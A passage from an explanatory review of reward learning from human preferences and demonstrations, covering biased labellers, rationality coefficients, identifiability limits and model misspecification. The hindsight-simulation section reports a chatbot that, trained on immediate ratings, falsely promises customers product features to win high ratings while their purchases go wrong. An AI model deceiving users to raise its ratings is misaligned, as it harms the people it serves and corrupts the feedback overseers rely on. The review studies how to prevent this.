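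The slippery bridge example shows the difference. If the clips stop just after the robot turns, a realist who judges by bootstrapped return picks the bridge 27% of the time. The optimist scores the bridge about 3.45, after losing a point for the turn, against 2 for the road, and picks it 81% of the time. If both clips continue until the parcel safely arrives, neither person has to predict the outcome, and both pick the bridge 88% of the time. A designer worried about planning biases therefore has a good reason to show finished behaviour, although the biases of judges who score decisions instead of outcomes would still affect their choices.

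Hyperbolic discounting can affect comparisons, because choosing between $100 and $110 is itself a comparison. Whether the chooser is naive or sophisticated matters less when they are judging someone else's actions. Beth takes the detour to protect herself from her later choice, but a judge watching a robot go to lunch has no such reason to prefer the detour unless they expect the robot to be tempted too.

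The warning about misspecification applies to comparisons too, as the example of the person who feared the bridge showed. The finding that biases can be informative probably matters less for comparisons. A demonstration reveals the small nearby reward only if the person happens to walk towards it, whereas a designer can ask the person to compare a clip that reaches the small reward with one that reaches nothing.

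### One coefficient for each kind of feedback

A much simpler correction keeps the noisily rational model and adjusts only the rationality coefficient $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues estimate a separate coefficient for each kind of feedback, because picking the better of two clips is often easier than giving a good demonstration. They tell people which reward to pursue, collect a few answers, and choose the value of $\beta$ that makes those answers most probable. They then use that value to interpret answers about an unknown reward.

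Changing $\beta$ is usually equivalent to rescaling the reward. The value of $\beta$ still matters here because the experiments fix the overall scale of the reward, and because a learner that combines several kinds of feedback has to weight each kind by its reliability.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the two-coin clip over the three-coin clip by mistake. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, this mistake has probability 0.27 under the true reward. If it assumes $\beta = 5$, the probability is 0.007, so one mistake is almost enough to rule out the true reward. Underestimating $\beta$ mainly slows learning.

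They also tested the fitted coefficient on simulated demonstrators with biases taken from Chan and colleagues. It gave better reward estimates than a fixed coefficient of 1 for demonstrators who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment. It did not help with optimists, whose best coefficient varied so much between rewards that a value fitted on known rewards did not transfer to unknown ones. No noisily rational demonstrator with any of the rewards the team tried behaved like a strong optimist. A full model of the bias often did much better than the fitted coefficient.

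For comparisons, they simulated short-sighted judges who discount later rewards in a clip. With a discount factor of 0.5, a judge values one coin at the first step at 1 and two coins at the third step at 0.5, and so prefers the clip with fewer coins. No positive $\beta$ predicts that preference. Fitting $\beta$ still improved the inferred rewards substantially, probably because discounting does not reverse the preference in many pairs, and a lower $\beta$ limits the damage from the pairs where it does. The improvement held over a narrower range of discount factors than for demonstrations, and outside that range even a perfect model of the bias could not recover the reward well.

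In a study with seven people, the fitted coefficient helped the learner learn from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the fitted coefficient led it to request comparisons from this group. The sample is too small to say much about people in general, and the comparisons did not involve the hidden events or false beliefs that make judging hard.

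### What a single coefficient cannot express

Lowering the coefficient moves every predicted choice towards an even split but never past it, so it cannot represent a bias that makes most people pick the worse clip.

Averaging over many people doesn't remove such a bias either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under psychological strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose that 20% of labels come from people in this state, and that it raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. If two answers would otherwise be chosen equally often, the comforting one is now chosen 53% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of this percentage more precise, and the learner infers that the comforting answer is worth 0.12 points more. This small difference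 can grow when a developer trains a language model on that reward with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the probability of the comforting answer relative to the other rises by a factor of 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper presents the effect as a hypothesis to test, without measurements of strained labellers.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives every worker a coefficient between −1 and 1 and estimates it together with the rewards. A worker at 0 answers at random, and one at −1 consistently prefers the worse item. The paper's algorithm handled large numbers of unreliable workers better than earlier methods did. The model suits crowdsourcing, where some people click at random or sabotage the task. But a negative coefficient reverses all of a worker's preferences at once, so the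 model doesn't suit a careful worker who judges most answers well but is always misled by long ones. Changing the sign of every reward and every coefficient also leaves all the predictions the same, so choosing between the two solutions requires some reason to believe that most workers are trying to answer correctly.

### Lowering the weight of suspect choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a different coefficient for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias explains the person's choice. The coefficient is then

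$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which the coefficient falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. A choice with $D = 0.3$ therefore gets a coefficient of 0.95, and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.05. The reward model trains with the usual logistic loss, with $\beta$ multiplying the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The team then uses it to train a language model.

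The experiments used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. In a classic example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. Each question in the experiments had a correct answer and an answer typical of a bias. A program, rather than people, labelled these pairs, marking the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four.

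The table shows how often the language model gave the correct answer on the larger set after training on different mixtures of labels. Before any training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

| Correct labels to biased labels | Coefficient fixed at 1 | Coefficient set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed coefficients and random ones did about as badly as a coefficient of 1. On the smaller set, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the alternatives. With only 21 test questions, though, its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Training did not significantly change performance on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

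The correct answer can win even when three-quarters of the labels oppose it and no coefficient is negative. For example, one question might have three biased labels and one correct label. With equal coefficients, the loss is lowest when the biased answer scores 1.1 points more than the correct one. If the biased labels have coefficients of 0.05 and the correct label 0.95, the loss is lowest when the correct answer scores about 2.6 points more. The method reduces the influence of the majority until the minority outweighs it, without reversing anybody's choice. If all four labels had favoured the biased answer, that answer would have won on this question, however small the coefficients.

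This also explains why the judge has to examine the chosen answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based the coefficient only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, all the labels for a question got the same coefficient and the majority won again. On the smaller set, this version was right 9.4% of the time, no better than a fixed coefficient.

Because $\beta$ depends on the choice, the formula is no longer a true choice model. If the correct answer is worth one point more, the formula gives a probability of 0.72 to picking the correct answer and 0.49 to picking the biased one, which add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence than as a description of how people choose.

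The method's success depends on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the rate of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed coefficient. For the four types on which the judge did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. In effect, the judge supplies much of the information about which answer is right. The published baselines are fixed and random coefficients, so it is unclear how much the human labels add beyond training on the judge's verdicts alone. The team also used questions with known answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$ and, on the larger set, to correct the judge. Such answers are hard to obtain for the tasks where people most need preference comparisons.

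### Giving the bias its own term

A choice model can represent a reversal if it adds the bias to the score. Shejole and colleagues describe two earlier methods that do this for comparisons. BARP, which Ferrara and colleagues published in 2024, gives each judge a bonus or penalty for items from a particular group:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(r_i - r_j) + \theta\,(g_i - g_j)\right]}}$$

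Here $g$ is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest, and $\theta$ is the judge's bias. FactorBT, a 2019 method by Bugakova and colleagues, assumes that a worker sometimes judges by quality and sometimes by an irrelevant feature, such as which item appears on the left of the screen.

The same idea could describe a judge's preference for long answers. If a short answer is one point better but the judge gives long answers a two-point bonus, the model predicts that the judge will pick the short one only 27% of the time. Once the learner has estimated the bonus, it can remove it and keep the one-point difference in quality.

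This is joint inference with a very simple model of the bias, and it needs neither a planner nor a language model as judge. But a designer has to decide in advance which features are irrelevant. Some readers want long answers for their detail, and a learner that treats their whole preference for length as bias will remove part of what they value.

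## Can choices show whether they came from a goal, a belief or a bias?

Every method for separating a person's goal from their mistakes has needed some assumption about how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem rests on an axiom about how people judge clips, and using a formula for optimism or hyperbolic discounting requires assuming even more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data can replace these assumptions. Gong and Zhang had to address this impossibility result when they tried to infer goals and beliefs together.

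### Five explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, biases and short-sightedness as well as their skill. The learner is given exactly what the person would do in every situation, and must infer which reward function and planner produced that behaviour.

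Choices alone can't rule out any reward function, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward into the person's behaviour. At the least, there is a planner that ignores the reward and behaves that way regardless. The table gives five explanations for why the person in the earlier example picks the road over the bridge, with the total reward each one assigns to the two routes.

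| Explanation | Bridge | Road | Best route for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants prompt delivery, thinks the bridge is slippery, picks what seems best | 4 | 2 | Bridge |
| Likes roads and picks the best option | 0 | 1 | Road |
| Dislikes roads and picks the worst option | 0 | −1 | Bridge |
| Wants nothing and picks roads out of habit | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Wants the opposite of prompt delivery, thinks the bridge is slippery, picks what seems worst | −4 | −2 | Road |

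All five explanations fit the choice. In the last row, the false belief makes the bridge look worth −1 and the road −2, so a person who picks the worst option picks the road. More choices would not help, because similar explanations exist for everything a person does. Giving 1 point to whatever the person does in each situation, and 0 to everything else, makes them a perfect maximiser, and changing the 1 to −1 makes them a perfect minimiser.

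*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that discusses the paper, compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. Nobody needs to choose between such theories to make predictions, but a robot at the river has to choose between the explanations because they lead to different routes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that no cautious policy avoids the problem, because whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

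### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several explanations fit the data equally well, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the behaviour, so a program that produces the pair needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour. The perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser and the creature of habit are all almost as simple as the behaviour, because a few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of them.

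The realistic explanation is probably more complex. In one experiment on anchoring, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that such an account is more complex than the odd explanations, but their conclusion hardly depends on this conjecture. The odd explanations are close to the minimum complexity, so the realistic one could be only slightly simpler. Simplicity also can't distinguish the realistic explanation from its mirror image in the last row of the table, since reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little code.

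These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

### What could rule out the wrong explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or when they choose well that it could not get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Shah and colleagues relied on such assumptions when they started their learner with a model of people as close to rational, or gave it the reward in some tasks. A weaker assumption is that people usually pick what they prefer when the options are simple and the outcomes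 are easy to see. This rules out the perfect minimiser, but choices cannot show whether the assumption is true.

Finished clips can distinguish fear of the bridge from dislike of it only under the same assumption. Without it, someone who picks the bridge after seeing both deliveries arrive could still be perfectly minimising some other reward. Even with the assumption, finished clips help less when people judge the decision instead of its result, or when the clip doesn't show something important.

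Evidence other than choices can do more to separate goals from beliefs. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has that hand. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the goals are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether it calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Doing this with a human brain would require knowing what its activity represents, which is hard to work out.

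An easier option is to ask people what they believe. Shaheen and colleagues did this when they had people rate how likely the elf was to slip on the ice. An answer is also a form of behaviour, and the learner has to assume that it is honest. But it seems safer to assume that people will answer a plain question truthfully than that their choices follow a particular formula.

### When the assumed model is nearly right

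A designer's assumption about how people choose will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of human choice can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the inferred one.

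In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their goal determines whether they favour low or high numbers. People with one extreme goal are also a billion times more likely to pick from one tiny interval than the learner's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, they still rarely pick from it, so the model describes nearly all their behaviour correctly. But if the only recorded number comes from that interval, it is overwhelming evidence for the extreme goal, and the learner will miss it because its model leaves out this quirk.

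Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded data. They also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved people. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. This sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

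When the model is wrong about the person's believed dynamics, $D$ is at most a constant times the error in the probabilities. For example, with four possible actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the constant is 800, so the bound rules out very little unless the error is tiny.

The experiments were more encouraging than that bound. In grid worlds and a lunar landing game, when simulated people had false beliefs or were short-sighted, errors in the inferred reward grew more slowly than errors in the assumed model of the person. The team also trained a policy to imitate ten real people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed in the landing game. They then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards this policy, and the inferred reward improved as the model did. But each step moved the model directly towards the observed behaviour, whereas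 a researcher who improves a model by guesswork may fix one error and introduce another. The learner also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

### Which errors are tolerable?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models of demonstrators can tolerate. They considered two standards of success. The first requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the second, which is stricter, requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

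| Learner's model of the person | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None, and even a correct model may not suffice |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong rationality coefficient |
| Maximises reward plus randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

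The noisily rational model works for many patterns of random errors, but it fails for the person who fears the bridge, because that person takes the worse route most often. More generally, all three models fail when there is an error in the dynamics or the discount factor.

Potential shaping explains why. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 predicts the same behaviour after adding $0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, so it can't tell whether this term belongs there. Suppose the person's discount factor is actually 0.98. The same term then equals

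$$\left[\,0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\right] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is harmless shaping, but the rest is a real reward for reaching certain states. If the potential is 1,000 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, a robot that uses the correct discount factor earns 10 extra points for every step that ends at the depot. Increasing the potential can make this extra reward arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

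The first paper left open whether small errors keep the learned reward close to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that this is not guaranteed. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave a distance of 0.5 or close to it, which they consider very large. For the noisily rational model, a wrong rationality coefficient is still harmless, but arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can allow distances close to 1.

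This result seems to contradict Hong and colleagues' more hopeful one because the two teams make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the equally good alternatives that shaping produces. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between reward numbers, since rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite behaviour. Their own result, however, requires a learner that can consider strange rewards, such as one with an enormous bonus at the depot. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the bad cases, provided the true reward is still among them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine and extend these results, but still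 consider it unrealistic to expect a behavioural model with no errors.

Both teams studied demonstrations, but Skalse and Abate's first paper defines its data broadly enough to include choices between clips. Potential shaping does not change cumulative advantage, so a learner that assumes people choose by cumulative advantage also needs the right discount factor and dynamics. This argument doesn't apply to partial return, because shaping changes it. The problem with partial return is that people who look ahead don't choose by it.

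### Learning more from uncertain decisions

Choices made under uncertainty can reveal more about a person's goals, even though uncertainty makes it harder to choose well. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfect test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about how people weigh freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities may decide differently.

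The mathematical setting is a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let $c$ measure how bad it is to treat someone unnecessarily, and $1-c$ how bad it is to miss a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor who starts treating at 20% therefore considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the doctor always knew who was having a heart attack, any threshold between 0 and 1 would lead to the same decisions, and no amount of data would reveal $c$.

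The number of decisions needed to estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. Borderline cases are the informative ones. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some imperfect decision makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of the evidence. In certain conditions, the learner can recover $c$ even without knowing which part.

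The same idea applies to the river crossing. If a safe crossing is worth 5 points, a fall into the water −5 and the road 3, the person should switch from the road to the bridge once they think at least 80% of crossings succeed. A designer can vary the chance of success and find where the person switches to learn how much worse a fall is than a late delivery.

But this requires knowing what probabilities the person believes. Suppose the doctor who treats at 20% thinks heart attacks are half as likely as they are. This doctor starts treating when the true probability is 40%, and a learner that uses the true probabilities infers that a missed heart attack is only 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Choices with uncertain outcomes give evidence about trade-offs that choices with certain outcomes don't, but a learner can't tell from these choices alone whether they came from those trade-offs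 or from false beliefs about the risk.

### Changing what happens next

A learner can also intervene and see how the person reacts. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examined when this reveals a bias that observation alone cannot. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and updates its beliefs after every result. An observer sees the user's picks but not the results, and wants to know whether the user perceives those results correctly.

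If the bias is fixed, a user's choices cannot show whether the user is biased. Suppose the user always recognises a success but mistakes one failure in five for a success. An option that works 50% of the time then seems to work 60% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option works 60% of the time. Any sequence of choices is provably as likely from one as from the other. In simulations, several classifiers identified the biased user correctly 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

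Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident biased users are in an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures. Some never abandon a bad option, and after 1,000 rounds biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones. An observer can detect the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user soon gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to tell the two kinds of user apart reliably when the observer could also dictate the choices. Waiting for the user to pick the option took 27 rounds but caused fewer failures for unbiased users.

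This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer knows in advance how each kind of user forms beliefs and chooses. The observer learns nothing from forced failures about a user with a fixed bias who never mistakes a failure for a success. It is still unknown whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias. The test identifies a user's bias but not their goal, and the researchers did not try it on people. They warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate a real user, and they would strictly prohibit fabricating outcomes. They think safe tests on people need consent, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence.

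### Is there a stable preference to find?

All of this work assumes that people have a reward function, even if their choices distort it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions that assumption with an experiment on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer about Lucifer and the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

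The result shows that people's explanations can be poor evidence of why they chose, but it is weaker evidence that the choices themselves were arbitrary. Participants could not see both answers on the explanation page, and someone may have a good reason for preferring one unfamiliar text but forget its wording a minute later. Some explanations of swapped choices matched the original answer. Participants also did not repeat their comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they would have chosen differently. Wu cites more direct evidence from earlier studies, in which secretly swapping people's choices changed their later preferences for faces and their voting intentions.

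Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing some labels in a standard data set. Reversing 10% of them at random reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check could easily miss. The typical gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved in a small model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were. Reversing the 30% of labels whose answers were hardest to tell apart did far more damage than reversing the easiest 30%. Unstable preferences would probably also do the most harm on close comparisons, since people are most likely to waver on them. The 91% of swaps that people missed is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong.

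*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that some labels do not measure preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, though the two mean the same thing. The paper argues that this matters most for judgments about values, such as whether an answer is harmful. When the team removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of annotators therefore matters a good deal, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better, because people who answer inconsistently may also hold different values.

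A variable preference can still be useful. If someone picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts, the logistic formula with a coefficient of 1 converts this to a difference of about 1.1 points, which the learner can use as a weak preference. If people have no opinion and answer at random, their choices split evenly and the formula correctly gives a difference of zero. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for preferences that vary because people give different weight to legitimate considerations. They object that the formula gives the same result when the variation has another cause. For example, the same 75% could arise because people favour whichever answer they read first, and the learner would then wrongly treat the chosen answer as better.

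One recommendation is to repeat some comparisons in later sessions, reword the instructions and randomise the order of the answers. These checks can expose random choices and many effects of presentation. They would not reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because both could choose consistently.

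## Can people's beliefs be corrected instead of modelled?

If a choice doesn't reveal what the person believed, the designer can try to correct the belief, or ask a question whose answer depends less on it, such as a comparison of clips that end in the same state. Researchers have also tried teaching people a rule for comparing clips, and showing them the consequences before they judge. If this works, a simple choice model fits the choices and the designer doesn't have to estimate the beliefs.

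### What should a person believe about the machine?

Besides testing whether expectations about a car change people's choices, Dandekar and colleagues ask which expectations would be best. The regret model assumes a flawless machine, and their example of a risky option and a safe one shows how this can lead to a worse choice, because the risky option is better only for a machine that can carry it out. Suppose the bridge is sound but the robot steers off it in three out of ten attempts. Someone who imagines perfect driving values the bridge at 4 points and the road at 2, so they pick the bridge, where this robot earns only 1 point on average, while someone who expects the accidents picks the road.

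An *ideal* belief leads a person to make choices from which the robot learns the best policy it can. It doesn't have to be accurate. Anyone who expects an accident more than one time in five will pick the road, so a person who thinks the robot fails half the time teaches it just as well as someone who knows the true figure.

These beliefs matter most when the machine takes whichever action people favour. Marklund and Van Roy proved that if it instead plans ahead using exact advantages, people's mistaken expectations about its policy cancel out.

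Dandekar and colleagues limit the damage from a belief that is not ideal:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The loss is the return the machine gives up by learning from the person's actual belief instead of an ideal one. The belief error $\delta$ is the largest difference, in any state, between the ideal belief's $Q$-values for the actions that the two beliefs favour. The machine loses at most $\delta$ at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. This bound assumes that people choose by the belief-based score and that training finds the policy their choices favour, so it leaves out errors from scarce data.

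One step of the proof doesn't follow. Adding up the losses requires the $Q$-values of a policy the machine learns, but $\delta$ uses those of the policy the ideal person imagines. Dandekar and colleagues do not derive the ideal belief from the learned policy, so the two policies can differ.

The river example shows that this matters. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose that training could produce a robot that always gets across. The bridge is then worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$ points and the road $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 1.7$, so the robot loses 1.8 points if a person's fears send it by road. The belief that the robot would fail 19% of the time counts as ideal, because someone who held it would still choose the bridge, but they would value the bridge at only 1.79. That makes $\delta$ 0.09 and the bound 0.9, half the real loss. A belief closer to 20% makes the bound even smaller, and when several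 beliefs are ideal, the definition takes the smallest disagreement. The bound is safe if the ideal belief describes the policy that the machine will learn.

The team also ran simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, with 20 random seeds and a discount factor of 0.7. With 50% action noise, which often stopped the machine from carrying out its chosen action, the average return was −8.45 when people's choices were simulated as if they believed the machine was flawless, and −7.36 when their beliefs matched its real abilities. With 10% noise, the belief in a flawless machine led to the higher return, 3.11 against 1.47. This doesn't contradict the theory, since an accurate belief need not be ideal, and chance may explain part of the difference. But it weakens the practical case for matching people's beliefs to the machine's abilities, which Dandekar and colleagues suggest doing by showing labellers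 representative runs.

### Teaching people how to choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to change how people turn rewards into choices, rather than what people believe. Besides rewording the question, they tested two stronger interventions in the delivery game. In one, about 40 people per group saw each clip's partial return or regret beside the picture, with no instruction to use it. A designer can't do this without knowing the true reward, but the test shows how much people's choices can change.

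In the other, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the scores. They practised on sample pairs, received feedback on which answers were correct, and heard which reasons to ignore. A further experiment gave people the same training and then moved them to a space game with different rewards. The table shows how often people picked the clip that the intended score favours.

| Intervention | Partial return, control group | Partial return, after intervention | Regret, control group | Regret, after intervention |
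|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases are statistically significant. Training in regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return. People also already leaned towards regret without training.

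The effect of the training itself is less certain than it looks in the table, because the trained groups also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest "score so far". Exclusions were also uneven. In the first training experiment, the team removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups for poor comprehension or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

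Partial return is attractive when people hold false beliefs, because someone who counts only the score so far doesn't need to predict an accident. But their judgment of a clip that stops as the robot turns onto the bridge then gives no information about the crossing, so the designer has to show finished trips.

Some problems with the formula remain even when people follow it faithfully. When people were trained to use partial return, the rewards learned from their preferences with that formula led to poor driving. The likely cause is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step. Results improved when the team added 50 artificial comparisons between a trip that reached the goal early and one still under way.

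### Showing people what happens next

A designer can show people the future instead of teaching them to ignore it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that advise customers. In its main task, the chatbot, but not the customer, can see the features of three products. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution may give a high rating to a chatbot that falsely promises one. In hindsight simulation, a *world model*, which predicts what would follow, simulates the purchase and its result before the judge rates the conversation.

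A rating given before the outcome depends on expectations the chatbot has raised, so training rewards it for raising them further. The simulated result of buying a given television does not depend on the sales talk, so training on ratings given after the customer sees that result does not reward the chatbot for distorting the customer's predictions, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

One large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, served as the world model and judge, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons per task. Customers scored −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A small chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. When the chatbot was trained with hindsight, the average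 rating was 0.41 and the average score was 0.18. The score was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots across ten scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Purchase score | Regret rate |
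|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have seen no warning, since the more harmful chatbot scored slightly higher there. The results are good evidence that the second chatbot served people better, but they aren't evidence that people give better labels after seeing a simulation, because an AI judge gave all the training feedback. The outcome was also simple, since it depended only on whether a product had one feature.

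Where consequences take longer to appear, the simulation has to run further. If judges see $N$ steps of the future, the rest can change the difference between two scores by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

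The formula accounts for what the simulation omits but not for its errors. If the world model wrongly treats the bridge as slippery, it will show the robot in the water three times in ten, and even a judge with no fear of bridges will then teach the robot to avoid them. Hindsight simulation replaces the person's beliefs with the simulator's predictions, which is an improvement only where those predictions are more accurate. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes similar previews for people who supervise AI agents, but supports the idea with scenarios instead of an experiment.

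### Informing or manipulating?

All these methods deliberately influence people's answers, so what the developer tells people should be true. But the theory of ideal beliefs can give a developer a reason to say something false. In the grid with 10% noise, persuading people that the machine was flawless would have produced a better machine than telling them the truth. Dandekar and colleagues discuss the difference between calibrating beliefs and manipulating them, and the exception in their results shows why developers can't tell the two apart by how well training turns out.

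Showing labellers accurate information is not enough either. A developer who shows them only the robot's crashes, or only its successes, can give them a false belief about how well it performs, even if the footage is real. The driving videos that moved people's choices in opposite directions worked in much this way. The footage has to represent what the robot usually does.

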